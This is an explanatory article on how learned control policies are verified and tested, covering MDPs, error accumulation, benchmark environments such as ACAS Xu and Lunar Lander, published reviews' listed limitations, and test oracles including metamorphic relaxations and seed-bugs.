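# Verifying and validating learned decision-making policies: the methods, their unresolved limitations, and why results differ between benchmarks

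## What a learned policy is and what it means to check one

A learned policy is a model, usually a neural network, that chooses one action after another in an environment that its own actions change. Engineers train such policies to drive cars, control robots and issue turn advisories to aircraft. They either reward good outcomes over many trial runs (reinforcement learning) or have the policy copy an expert's choices (imitation learning). Checking a policy means finding out whether it meets a stated requirement, such as never colliding, and whether meeting that requirement is enough for the intended use. The methods come from software testing, statistics and formal verification, which proves facts about programs and machines.

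### A decision problem, step by step

*Lunar Lander*, a training environment in the open-source library Gymnasium, is a small example. A spacecraft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad at coordinates (0, 0). At every step the policy receives eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, the angle, the angular velocity, and two yes-or-no values showing whether each leg touches the ground. It returns one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The simulator computes where the craft is a moment later, and the policy returns another action.

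The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the numerical reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π maps what the agent observes to an action. The network typically produces one score per action, and a deterministic policy takes the action with the highest score. Running the policy from a starting state s₀ yields a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on until the run ends. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards along the trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

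Many papers simplify by treating the observation and the state as the same thing. The lander's eight numbers, for example, leave out the shape of the ground around the landing pad, which varies from run to run. Some policies use memory to make up for missing information. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates stateless policies, which use only the current observation, from stateful ones, which use recurrent networks to take earlier observations into account.

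The lander's reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3, and the run ends with 100 points for a safe landing or minus 100 for a crash. Gymnasium counts a run as solved at 200 points. A policy can average more than that and still crash after some starting pushes, so a requirement like "never crash" has to be stated separately from the reward.

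### Why a policy is harder to check than an image classifier

A policy's actions affect its later inputs, whereas an image classifier does not influence which pictures it receives. The classifier's error rate on a fair sample is therefore a reasonable guide to its error rate in use. With a policy, one mistake can lead to another. A lander that fires a side engine slightly too long tilts to an angle that may have been rare in training, where its next choice is less reliable. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can be robust at every single step and still become unsafe over a long run.

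There is a bound on how bad this can get in imitation learning. Suppose a policy disagrees with its expert with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, and each step of a run costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by two of them that over T steps, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε, and after it the policy may go wrong at every remaining step, adding up to T to the cost. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, whereas mistakes that didn't affect later steps would add at most 0.1 on average. The bound is tight because in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

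If ε is instead the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T rather than quadratically. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. How much errors accumulate therefore depends partly on the environment.

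A policy can match an expert's actions with almost perfect accuracy and still get far worse results in play. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player has to avoid holes. The policy agrees with the expert in every state except one, where it steps towards a hole.

Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, found something similar by experiment. They trained agents for a simple driving game, some by imitating optimal actions computed by a search algorithm and others by reinforcement learning. On individual choices, the plain imitation learners picked the optimal action most often, and the reinforcement learners picked more actions that made a crash unavoidable. Over whole runs, however, the reinforcement learners reached the goal most often. Gros and colleagues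 explain that the fastest route passes close to the walls, where a slight deviation is fatal, while the reinforcement learners took longer routes that avoided the places where they might have chosen badly.

Errors do not always accumulate, however. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) tested a reinforcement-learned driving policy in a simulator by forcing its steering hard left or hard right on randomly chosen frames of ten-second runs. The car mostly steered back, and none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision when one frame in a hundred was altered. The collision rate was 2.3% with a tenth of the frames altered and 11.5% with half of them altered. Randomly placed errors are a fairly mild test, since a policy's own mistakes are likely to cluster in the situations it handles badly. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to count every odd action as a failure, and Pang and colleagues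 count only dangerous outcomes such as collisions.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a policy satisfies a stated requirement, either by proof or with a stated statistical confidence. Validation means checking that the policy, and the requirement itself, serve the intended use in the real setting. Usage varies. Mazouni and colleagues, for example, use "verification" mainly for methods that aim at proof and put testing in a separate category.

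The lander shows why verifying a policy may not validate it. Gymnasium lists a known bug in its simulator that makes the side thrusters change position on the craft's body as the craft turns, which produces a torque that depends on orientation. A correct proof that a policy never crashes in this simulator would be weak evidence about a craft whose thrusters stay fixed to its body, and further proofs in the simulator would not reveal the bug.

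### What the checker can see

White-box access to a policy includes its weights and architecture, while black-box access is limited to its inputs and outputs. With the weights, a tool can calculate how each layer transforms a whole region of inputs at once. Without them, testers usually follow the procedure that *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) describes. The tester sets the environment to a chosen initial state, lets the policy act until the run ends, and passes the result to a test oracle, the rule that decides whether the run passes or fails.

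The distinction between white-box and black-box methods only loosely matches the distinction between proof and testing. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, obtained proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance policy just by running its networks. They rounded the state of the two aircraft to a finite grid, so that running the networks on the relevant grid points covered every case. Such a proof holds only for the system with rounding added, and the original may behave differently.

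The access a method needs to the environment is separate from the access it needs to the policy. Deep statistical model checking, one of the methods Mazouni and colleagues review, treats the policy as a black box but requires a formal, executable model of the decision problem. Other methods need only a black-box simulator.

### One decision or a whole run

A single-decision analysis examines one action choice in isolation. The analyst picks a region X of inputs, such as all sensor readings within some margin of "obstacle straight ahead", and a set Y of unacceptable outputs, then checks whether any input in X produces an output in Y. This requires no model of the environment. A closed-loop analysis examines how the policy and its environment affect each other over time. The analyst picks a set of initial states and checks whether any trajectory from them enters an unsafe state. Marzari and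 colleagues, who call the two kinds of analysis "step-wise" and "multi-step", describe the single-decision tools as the most mature and say the closed-loop tools are more expressive but require far more computation.

Checking single decisions and checking the closed loop can give very different impressions of the same policy. One well-known single-decision property requires the aircraft system to command a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Networks can satisfy this for every relevant input and the aircraft can still collide, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on the advisories that follow. Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. They were trying to prove safety but found near-collisions, usually in less than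 a minute of computing. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

### The three verdicts

A verifier can return one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that the requirement holds for every input or run the question covers. "Violated" means that the verifier has found a counterexample, a specific input or run that breaks the requirement. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or its calculation was too coarse to reach either conclusion, so this verdict is not evidence that the policy is safe or unsafe.

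Many papers instead report "SAT" and "UNSAT", short for satisfiable and unsatisfiable, but they disagree on what these mean. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for neural network verifiers, in which each specification describes a counterexample. UNSAT therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property is proved, while SAT means that the property is violated. Mazouni and colleagues do the reverse, using SAT for a policy that always satisfies its specification and UNSAT for one with a counterexample, so a reader who applies one paper's convention to the other will mistake failures for proofs.

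### Benchmarks that recur

ACAS Xu, the aircraft system just mentioned, helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers computed the policy from an MDP as a very large table, and a later design replaced the table with 45 small networks, compressing it by a factor of 1,000. According to Bak and Tran, the policy has seven inputs: the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The last two determine which network runs, so each network takes only the other five. The five possible actions are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to either side at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second. A run fails if there is a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left. In studies of single decisions, the policy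 fails if its advisory breaks a stated property.

In Cart Pole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy has four inputs (position, velocity, angle and angular velocity) and two actions. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the run ends if the pole leans more than 12 degrees, if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The published input ranges for position and angle are twice as wide as these limits, so a single-decision analysis over the full ranges includes states where the run would already have ended.

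Lunar Lander has eight inputs and four actions. Mazouni and Gotlieb count a run as a failure if the craft crashes or leaves the visible area.

In Racetrack, the driving game from the comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning, a car moves on a grid. In the version that Gros and colleagues use, the policy reads 15 numbers: position, velocity, the distance to a wall in eight directions and three distances to the goal. It then chooses one of nine accelerations. The chosen acceleration has no effect one time in ten, which simulates a wet road. The policy fails if the car hits a wall or leaves the map.

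Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving that is by far the most realistic of the five. It has no fixed number of inputs, because users choose the sensors, the weather and the streets. The policies that Pang and colleagues tested read camera images and set steering and acceleration. A run fails if the car hits another vehicle or a building.

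The number of things a tester can vary can differ from the number of inputs to the policy, because most test generators change only the starting situation. For Lunar Lander, Mazouni and Gotlieb hold the landscape fixed and vary only the two components of the initial push, so the search has two dimensions even though the policy has eight inputs. A benchmark can thus be considerably smaller for a test generator than for a verifier. The search in their CARLA set-up has 406 dimensions.

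### The order of work

Published reviews describe the methods for checking a learned policy and the limitations that remain. Checking starts with stating the requirement and deciding what counts as a fault, since every later result depends on that choice. The next step is proof, first for single decisions and then, where the computation allows, for whole runs. Where proof isn't feasible, repeated simulation can estimate how often the policy fails, and a directed search can look for the situations in which it does. A result may not hold beyond the benchmark that produced it. A policy may pass in one environment and fail in another, and the rankings of verification tools and test generators also change from one benchmark family to the next.

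## What the published reviews cover and which limitations they list

Six reviews published between 2019 and 2026 cover different parts of this work. Some deal with machine learning in general and others only with learned policies, and their methods for selecting papers differ. A limitation may therefore appear in one review and not in another because the two reviews cover different papers.

### Scope and selection

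*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) is the broadest of the reviews. It surveys ways of producing evidence that a learned component is safe enough for its intended use, and it divides development into four stages: managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. If a test or proof fails during verification, the developers return to data management or training. The paper also warns that machine-learning engineers use "model validation" to mean the repeated evaluation of a model during training, which is not validation in the software-engineering sense.

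*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) is a systematic review, meaning that it follows a documented procedure for finding and accepting papers. It covers research that could help a third party to certify learned systems, mainly in transport. Searches for work from January 2015 to September 2020 returned 13,464 results. Removing duplicates and irrelevant hits left 1,463, which two of the authors judged independently. They agreed to accept 163 and reject 1,000. They disagreed about the other 300 and accepted 86 of them after discussion. More than a third of the papers accepted at this stage were therefore ones they had first disagreed about, even though they had written rules. Further checks reduced the selection, and four additions from reference lists brought it to 217. Only about 12% of these papers concern reinforcement learning.

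*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers software that interacts with physical machinery, such as cars and aircraft, whether or not the software is learned. It treats the system as a black box in a simulator and leaves out formal verification. The surveyed methods aim to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. All nine tools compared look for failures, but only one also searches for the most likely failure and only one estimates the probability of failure.

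The other three reviews concentrate on policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) covers methods that aim at proof, including replacing a network with a simpler program that is easier to verify and adding a shield that blocks unsafe actions. Landers and Doryab found most of their sources through Google Scholar and favoured work from 2018 onwards.

Mazouni and colleagues cover both testing and formal verification, but review only 18 papers, published between 2018 and early 2023. They considered the topic too narrow for an automated keyword search, so they started from the 2022 editions of leading AI and software engineering conferences, looked through earlier surveys, and followed up references. They accepted preprints and acknowledge that their selection is not exhaustive. The earlier surveys included those by Corso and colleagues and Tambon and colleagues,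 so agreement among these three reviews is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent searches would be.

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues cover only the verification of policies after training and do not explain how they chose the papers. Only three of the 17 entries in their table of methods analyse whole runs.

### How the choice of papers affects the lists

Mazouni and colleagues identify five recurring limitations. Most of them concern testing because 13 of the 18 papers they selected are about testing and only five are about formal verification.

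Many test generators create new situations by altering old ones. Even if a generator could in principle test any policy, an expert has to decide which alterations make sense for each new decision problem. The altered situations may also be unrealistic or impossible. One generator joins the beginning of one recorded run to the end of another, and its designers had trouble ensuring that the combined run could happen. Others change the surroundings during a simulation and rely on hand-written rules to prevent unrealistic changes, such as sudden shifts in the weather. MDPFuzz, built by Pang and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by making its alterations before the run starts.

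Parameters also cause difficulties, either because there are many or because small changes to them greatly affect the results. DeepCollision, a test generator for driving policies, trains a second policy to alter the car's surroundings until the car crashes. When this second policy acted at very short intervals, the simulated traffic sometimes became chaotic, and crashes in such traffic are poor evidence of how the car would behave on a real road.

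Mazouni and colleagues also warn of spurious results, in which a test oracle counts correct behaviour as a failure. Some test generators add fog or rain to a camera image and report a fault if the network's output changes too much. This rule works only if the right action stays the same, but a driver may have good reason to act differently in thick fog. Three of the four methods Mazouni and colleagues cite for this problem test reactions to separate images, so their evidence comes mainly from single decisions rather than whole runs.

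The remaining limitation is narrow applicability. Some methods work only on recurrent networks, and others must compare the outputs of several networks trained for the same task. One method can check conditions that must hold at every step, such as never touching a wall, but not requirements about the order of events.

Marzari and colleagues list almost entirely different challenges: recurrent policies, groups of policies acting together, environments that are uncertain or change over time, rare failures in long runs, and transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Only one method in their table handles transformers, and it is the only one they mark as unsuitable for direct use on trained policies. They do not discuss unrealistic test cases, because they do not cover test generators.

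Two reviews describe the same gap in verifying recurrent networks as different limitations. Mazouni and colleagues cite a verifier for recurrent policies as an example of narrow applicability, because it was built for that one type of network. Marzari and colleagues list the lack of good methods for recurrent policies as the limitation. A verifier for such a policy must determine which memory contents a real sequence of observations could produce, and current methods often include impossible ones.

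### Where the reviews agree

The table below groups the limitations that five of the reviews raise. It leaves out the review by Ashmore and colleagues, which arranges open challenges by stage of development. A review missing from a row may still treat that problem as unsolved.

| Limitation | Raised by | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Poor scaling | Corso and colleagues; Tambon and colleagues; Landers and Doryab; Mazouni and colleagues; Marzari and colleagues | Cost grows too quickly with the network, the environment or the length of the run |
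| Requirements that are hard to state | Corso and colleagues; Tambon and colleagues; Landers and Doryab | Tools need formal properties, and experts struggle to write down all the ones that matter |
| Uncertain environments | Tambon and colleagues; Landers and Doryab; Marzari and colleagues | Many methods assume that the environment's behaviour is known or handle chance poorly |
| Unreliable tests | Tambon and colleagues; Mazouni and colleagues | Generated situations may be unrealistic, and test oracles may misjudge them |
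| Expert effort | Mazouni and colleagues | People must define the alterations and tune the parameters |
| Recurrent policies and transformers | Marzari and colleagues | Most verifiers do not represent memory or long histories well |
| Several policies acting together | Landers and Doryab; Marzari and colleagues | The number of joint states and actions grows rapidly |
| Weak benchmarks and few comparisons | Tambon and colleagues; Mazouni and colleagues; Marzari and colleagues | Test problems are often simple, and whole-run verification has no standard set |
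| Results that offer little help with repair | Landers and Doryab; Mazouni and colleagues | A counterexample alone may not show how to correct the policy |

Poor scaling is the only limitation that appears in all five reviews, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Mazouni and colleagues leave it out of their main list only because they regard the heavy computation that some verification methods need as already well known. For formal verification, Landers and Doryab explain that the worst-case number of cases rises from 2ⁿ for one decision by a network with n nodes to 2ᵗⁿ for t decisions in a row. With only ten nodes and ten decisions, it rises from about a thousand to about 10³⁰. A black-box search tests the policy in simulation and does not have to analyse the nodes, but according to Corso and colleagues it has to choose among a huge number of possible sequences of disturbances,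 such as gusts of wind or movements by pedestrians.

The reviewers' complaints about benchmarks also differ. Tambon and colleagues found that researchers relied heavily on standard image collections, such as handwritten digits, and that only about a fifth of the datasets came from aviation or driving. Marzari and colleagues say that standard benchmarks for whole runs are lacking because the environment, its uncertainty and requirements that extend over time are hard to model.

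Two papers can both report success in the same environment after checking different requirements, so their results may not be comparable. Landers and Doryab's list of common test problems includes four kinds of requirement for Cart Pole: limits on the pole's angle, limits on the cart's position, stability of the whole system, and that small input errors leave the policy's action unchanged.

### Which requests researchers have met

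Mazouni and colleagues reviewed a verification method that groups states according to a set of conditions. One limitation is that the user has to supply these conditions, which takes considerable work. Mazouni and colleagues note that two of the method's designers had already published a way to find them automatically.

Mazouni and colleagues also asked for more comparison studies, and researchers have partly met this request. The annual neural network verification competition compares verifiers, and Mazouni and Gotlieb have since published a replication study of test generators. Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers on policies for ACAS Xu, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Dubins Rejoin, an aircraft formation task, but only for single decisions. Many of the tools perform similarly on ACAS Xu. On the other tasks, tools that calculate approximate bounds on a network's outputs handle growing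 numbers of problems better than exact solvers do.

Mazouni and colleagues particularly wanted a study of how formal verification and testing compare as problems get larger. Marzari and colleagues compare verifiers only with other verifiers, so they do not provide one.

Such a study would be difficult to design. It would need the same policy, environment and requirement for both approaches, and even then the test generator might have far fewer inputs to vary than the verifier, as in Lunar Lander. If the policy meets the requirement, a verifier may prove this, whereas a test generator can only run out of time without finding a failure. Researchers can compare the two directly only on problems where a failure exists, for example by measuring how long each takes to find one.

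Measuring how much computation a failure-finding tool uses would also require care. Corso and colleagues report that in a 2019 competition for such tools, one called falsify needed only one simulation on some problems, but that count excluded the simulations used to train it. They suggest that future competitions also compare running times.

Mazouni and colleagues also asked for results that give engineers more than a pass or fail verdict. They already knew of one method, ProVe, that calculates what share of an input region leads to a violation. Newer methods map the inputs that produce unsafe actions. An exact map can be slow to compute. On one aircraft task it took 6,352 seconds, while approximate methods covered about 90% of the unsafe region in 13 seconds or less. On Lunar Lander, Marzari and colleagues report that PREMAP covered 75.1% of the unsafe region in 85 seconds without error,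 while ε-ProVe covered 76.5% in 12 seconds with an error of 0.5%. The figures come from earlier work by Marzari, who also helped develop ε-ProVe, so an independent comparison would be useful.

These maps only partly meet the request, because they describe single decisions. They show where a policy would choose badly but not how often it would reach those regions. A small unsafe region that most runs pass through may matter more than a large one that the policy almost never reaches.

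Tambon and colleagues wanted researchers to extend guarantees for learned controllers beyond toy problems and simple control tasks. Testers now use detailed driving simulators such as CARLA to search for failures, but Marzari and colleagues still compare verifiers on policies for small tasks with few inputs.

Landers and Doryab call for better ways to repair human-readable policies, such as decision trees, when a verifier finds a violation. Marzari and colleagues suggest using maps of unsafe regions to guide further training. These maps would show developers where to concentrate, but would not repair the policy automatically. Developers would also have to verify the retrained policy again, because training can introduce new faults.

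Landers and Doryab also wanted more work on environments that involve chance. Some methods can now bound the probability that a run breaks a requirement, but Marzari and colleagues still consider rare failures over long runs an open problem.

There has been less progress on groups of policies, which Landers and Doryab called under-explored in 2023. Marzari and colleagues formally define the problem for agents that cooperate towards a shared goal, but they still don't know when checking each agent separately is enough to show that the whole group is safe. For example, two delivery robots might each choose a reasonable action and still block each other in a corridor.

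## Stating the requirement and deciding what counts as a fault

To check whether a car's policy meets a requirement such as "do not collide", engineers have to turn the requirement into a condition a program can evaluate. The condition can apply to one action, every state or a whole run. Each version leaves something out, and a policy can pass one and fail another.

### From a demand to a checkable condition

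A condition on one action might require the car to brake whenever the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away and getting closer. Whoever writes such a rule has to know the right action in advance. The rule counts a safe move into an empty lane as a violation. It also passes a policy that reaches the 20-metre mark too fast to stop in time, as long as it then brakes.

Rules about single actions can also miss problems that come from combinations of actions. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states, such as two rooms on a delivery robot's route. From either room, the robot can go to its goal or to the other room. Going to the other room is never a mistake in itself, because the robot can reach the goal from there. But a policy that always chooses the other room goes back and forth forever.

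An invariant is a condition that must hold in every state of a run. For example, *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) counts a run as a failure if any state in it meets a failure condition, such as a crash into another car. Testers can then judge a policy by what its actions lead to, without specifying which actions are right. However, avoiding crashes doesn't require progress, so a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the invariant. Rules that depend on the past are also hard to express as invariants. At a junction where the first car to arrive goes first, the positions of the waiting cars don't show whose turn it is. Engineers can sometimes solve this by recording the order of arrival in the state.

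A temporal property is a condition on the whole sequence of states. Engineers usually write it in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, "always no collision, and eventually at the destination" rules out a car that avoids collisions by staying parked. A test that stops after ten minutes can't show that a car would never have arrived, so testers add a deadline, and whether a slow but careful policy passes may depend on the deadline they choose. If the environment is random, they also have to decide whether the property must hold in every possible run or only with some minimum probability.

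### Why a low reward is not a violation

The reward can't replace any of these conditions. In Highway, a driving game that Eniser and colleagues built, the car gains 100 points for reaching the end of the road and loses 100 for a crash. A discount factor of 0.95 shrinks either amount by 5% for every step taken before it. The best possible score is about 30, because even a fast drive takes more than 20 steps. A car that takes 60 steps scores about 5 without breaking any rule.

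Averages can also hide crashes. In Lunar Lander, the policy that Eniser and colleagues trained averages 21 points. A policy could average about 21 by always arriving safely after 30 steps, or by scoring 30 in nine runs out of ten and crashing at the tenth step in the remaining one.

Steinmetz and colleagues argue that testing for something other than the training objective often makes sense. For example, training may reward a driving policy for both speed and safety. Nobody can expect the policy to find the fastest route every time, but it must avoid crashes.

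Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, use low rewards to guide their search for failures but fixed rules to decide what counts as a failure. A two-legged robot fails if its body hits the ground. A taxi fails if it drives into a wall or attempts an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger when it has none.

### The test oracle and the oracle problem

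These rules are test oracles. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define an oracle in two steps. A test case x consists of a starting state and a key that fixes all the random events in the simulator. Running policy π on x produces a trajectory, exec(x, π). A test criterion TC then maps the trajectory to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure:

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

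The oracle problem arises when nobody can supply such a rule because the correct result is unknown, ambiguous or impractical to work out. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) lists machine-learning models among the systems where this is common. For a driving policy, it is usually easy to tell that the car has crashed, but hard to tell whether the policy could have avoided the crash.

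A run can fail without revealing a fault in the policy. In Cart Pole, for example, a run fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees. Suppose the pole starts at 11 degrees to the right and is falling so fast that it will pass 12 degrees at the next step whether the cart moves left or right. Those are the only two actions, so no policy could prevent the failure.

Now suppose the pole starts at rest, leaning 4 degrees to the right. Moving the cart right, back under the pole, would keep it from falling. If the policy instead keeps moving the cart left until the pole falls, the run fails in the same way as before, but this time the policy is at fault. An oracle that checks only the pole's angle returns the same verdict for both runs.

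Most cases are harder to settle. If the outcome takes 20 steps to become clear and the policy can take either of two actions at each step, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences of actions to try.

### Comparing the policy with a better one

Steinmetz and colleagues count a state as a bug if another policy would do better from there. They write V^π(s) for the result that policy π achieves from state s, and V\*(s) for the best result that any policy could achieve. The state is a bug if

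|V^π(s) − V\*(s)| > 0

When the aim is to avoid failure, a run's result is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. With the pole at 11 degrees, V^π and V\* are both 0, so there is no bug. With the pole at 4 degrees, V^π is 0 and V\* is 1, so there is a bug. Under a different aim, such as reaching a goal as efficiently as possible, a run that reaches the goal by a detour also reveals a bug.

V\* is usually unknown. Steinmetz and colleagues hoped that estimates would help, since planning researchers have many ways to calculate a lower bound on the cost of any plan. Suppose that the policy's plan costs 10 and the lower bound is 6. The best plan may still cost 10, in which case the policy has done nothing wrong. Only a plan that costs less than 10 would confirm a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that, with bounds alone, comparing them with those of a second state doesn't remove the need to find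 a better plan.

One test oracle searches for a better solution near the policy's own by trying every sequence of up to two actions and then letting the policy take over. If the policy then reaches a goal it missed before, the original state was a bug. This oracle confirmed 98% of the failures as avoidable in Transport, a delivery problem, but only 20% in VisitAll, another problem. All the failures were avoidable, because every action in both problems can be undone.

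In other problems, hardly any failures were bugs. Steinmetz and colleagues wrote exact oracles for three planning problems in which a wrong move can make the goal unreachable. On average, 4.6% of the failing test states were bugs in one problem and 1.1% in another. In the third, Spanner, the policy failed from nearly all the test states, and none of them was a bug. The test generator had reached these states by random walks, which often made the goal unreachable before the policy took over. Counting failures alone would have given a very poor score to a policy that solved every solvable test state.

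These experiments used deterministic problems with known rules. Betten and colleagues apply a simpler version of the idea to simulators. They run several trained policies on each test and keep the test only if at least one passes, which proves that it is solvable. Among the tests they keep, they favour those that most of the policies fail. But they also discard any solvable test that all of the policies fail, and such a test might reveal a weakness that the policies share.

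### Comparing an easier version of the same situation

Eniser and colleagues avoid searching for a better policy by using metamorphic testing, which checks whether the results of related runs are consistent. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates the general method with factorials. Whatever a program returns for n!, its answer for (n + 1)! should be n + 1 times as large. A tester can check this rule, called a metamorphic relation, without knowing the correct value of either factorial. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues point out in *Gimitest* (2026) that satisfying the relation is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. For example, a program that returns 0 for every factorial satisfies this relation but is wrong.

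Relations between a policy's actions are difficult to write. Gross and colleagues suggest doubling the gravity in Lunar Lander and expecting the policy to use more thrust, but someone has to know that more thrust is the right response. Eniser and colleagues instead compare outcomes, counting a bug when the policy solves a situation but fails an easier, "relaxed" version of it. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also compares outcomes by requiring language-model agents to reach the same final state from two descriptions of the same task.

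Suppose that a robot moves one square at a time across this grid and sees the positions of all the holes:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | | | | | |
| **Middle** | start | | hole | | goal |
| **Bottom** | | hole A | | hole B | |

With all three holes in place, the policy takes the robot up, along the top row and down to the goal. The tester then fills in hole A. The policy now chooses the bottom row, and the robot falls into hole B. The route along the top is still open, so the tester knows, without searching for a route, that the robot could have avoided this failure.

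A situation t relaxes a situation s if every policy for s has a counterpart for t that succeeds whenever the original does. If the policy under test fails in both, the comparison is inconclusive, because the failures may be unavoidable. The change also has to be small. A policy that succeeds in a hard situation will probably succeed in a far easier one too, so a drastic relaxation rarely reveals a fault.

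Eniser and colleagues removed cars from Highway, lowered the ground in Lunar Lander and smoothed the terrain for a walking robot. In Highway, they could calculate exactly which failures were avoidable, and their oracle found an average of 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures among the test situations. In Lunar Lander, they used a search to examine the policy's failures and found that at least half were unavoidable.

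People still have to think of the relaxations, and a plausible one can be wrong. Gross and colleagues relaxed Cart Pole by reducing the pole's angle and found over 100 bugs. But suppose the pole leans to the right and is swinging quickly back to the left. If the tester starts it upright at the same speed, it may topple to the left, so the supposedly easier situation is harder. Reducing the angle is safer when the pole starts almost at rest.

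*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) showed how to derive relaxations automatically for deterministic planning problems with known rules. The resulting oracles found bugs much faster than oracles that search for better plans. Most simulators don't come with a description of their rules that such a method could use.

### When the environment is random

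In a random environment, a policy can make the best choice and still fail. Suppose a robot can cross a river by an old bridge, which collapses in half of all runs, or a new one, which collapses in 1%. The robot chooses the new bridge, and it collapses. A tester who replays the run with the same random events might find that the old bridge holds, which means another policy would have succeeded. Eniser and colleagues call the failed run a "seed-bug", after the random seed that fixes the simulator's events. This one is not a bug in the ordinary sense, because the new bridge was the right choice.

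For random environments, they define a bug by probabilities. A state is a bug if the policy's probability of failing from there, P(π, s), is higher than the lowest probability that any policy could achieve, P\*(s). Relaxation still works in principle. If t is easier than s but the policy fails more often on t, then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t)

The tester observes that the policy fails more often on t than on s. The best possible policy would fail on s no more often than this one does, and it would fail on t no more often than on s, because t is easier. The tested policy therefore fails on t more often than it has to.

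The tester has to estimate these probabilities. Eniser and colleagues ran the policy 50 times from each state and compared a state with up to 500 harder versions. If the policy's true failure rate were 10% on both states, 50 runs of each would still show fewer failures on the harder one about 43% of the time. Hundreds of such comparisons would almost certainly produce a false report. Eniser and colleagues found 50 runs reasonable for their games and left proper statistical tests to future work.

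Seed-bugs take much less computation to check. In Lunar Lander, 98% of the seed-bugs the oracle reported also passed a comparison of estimated probabilities. The share could be lower in an environment where chance has more influence on outcomes.

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, ignore probabilities and consider the worst case. They call a state safe if some policy can avoid failure from it whatever happens, and they call a safe state a bug if the policy under test can still fail from it. This removes the need for estimates, but it misses some bad decisions. Neither bridge is certain to hold, so if the robot has to cross, its starting state is unsafe and can't be a bug, even if the policy chooses the old bridge and makes a collapse 50 times as likely.

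### Finding the decision at fault

Steinmetz and colleagues define a bug as a state from which something avoidable goes wrong later, even though the action taken in that state may be good. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. The state in which it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, because the run from there ends in an avoidable crash. Jain and colleagues use "fault" only for a decision that takes the system from a safe state to one that may be unsafe, meaning that no policy could guarantee to avoid failure from there.

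One method finds faults by working backwards along a failed run and checking whether each state was safe. The best algorithm tested found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and nearly always exactly one. It took a fraction of a second to check most states. However, *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) reports that the algorithm's running time can grow exponentially in the worst case, and offers a practical alternative. Both need a model that lists every possible outcome of each action, which a driving simulator such as CARLA does not normally provide.

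### Spurious results

In their 2023 review, Mazouni and colleagues name DeepTest and DeepRoad among the tools that can report correct behaviour as a fault. Both change the weather in camera images of the road and assume that the correct action stays the same. DeepRoad alters the images with a generative model trained on pictures of the same driving situations in different weather.

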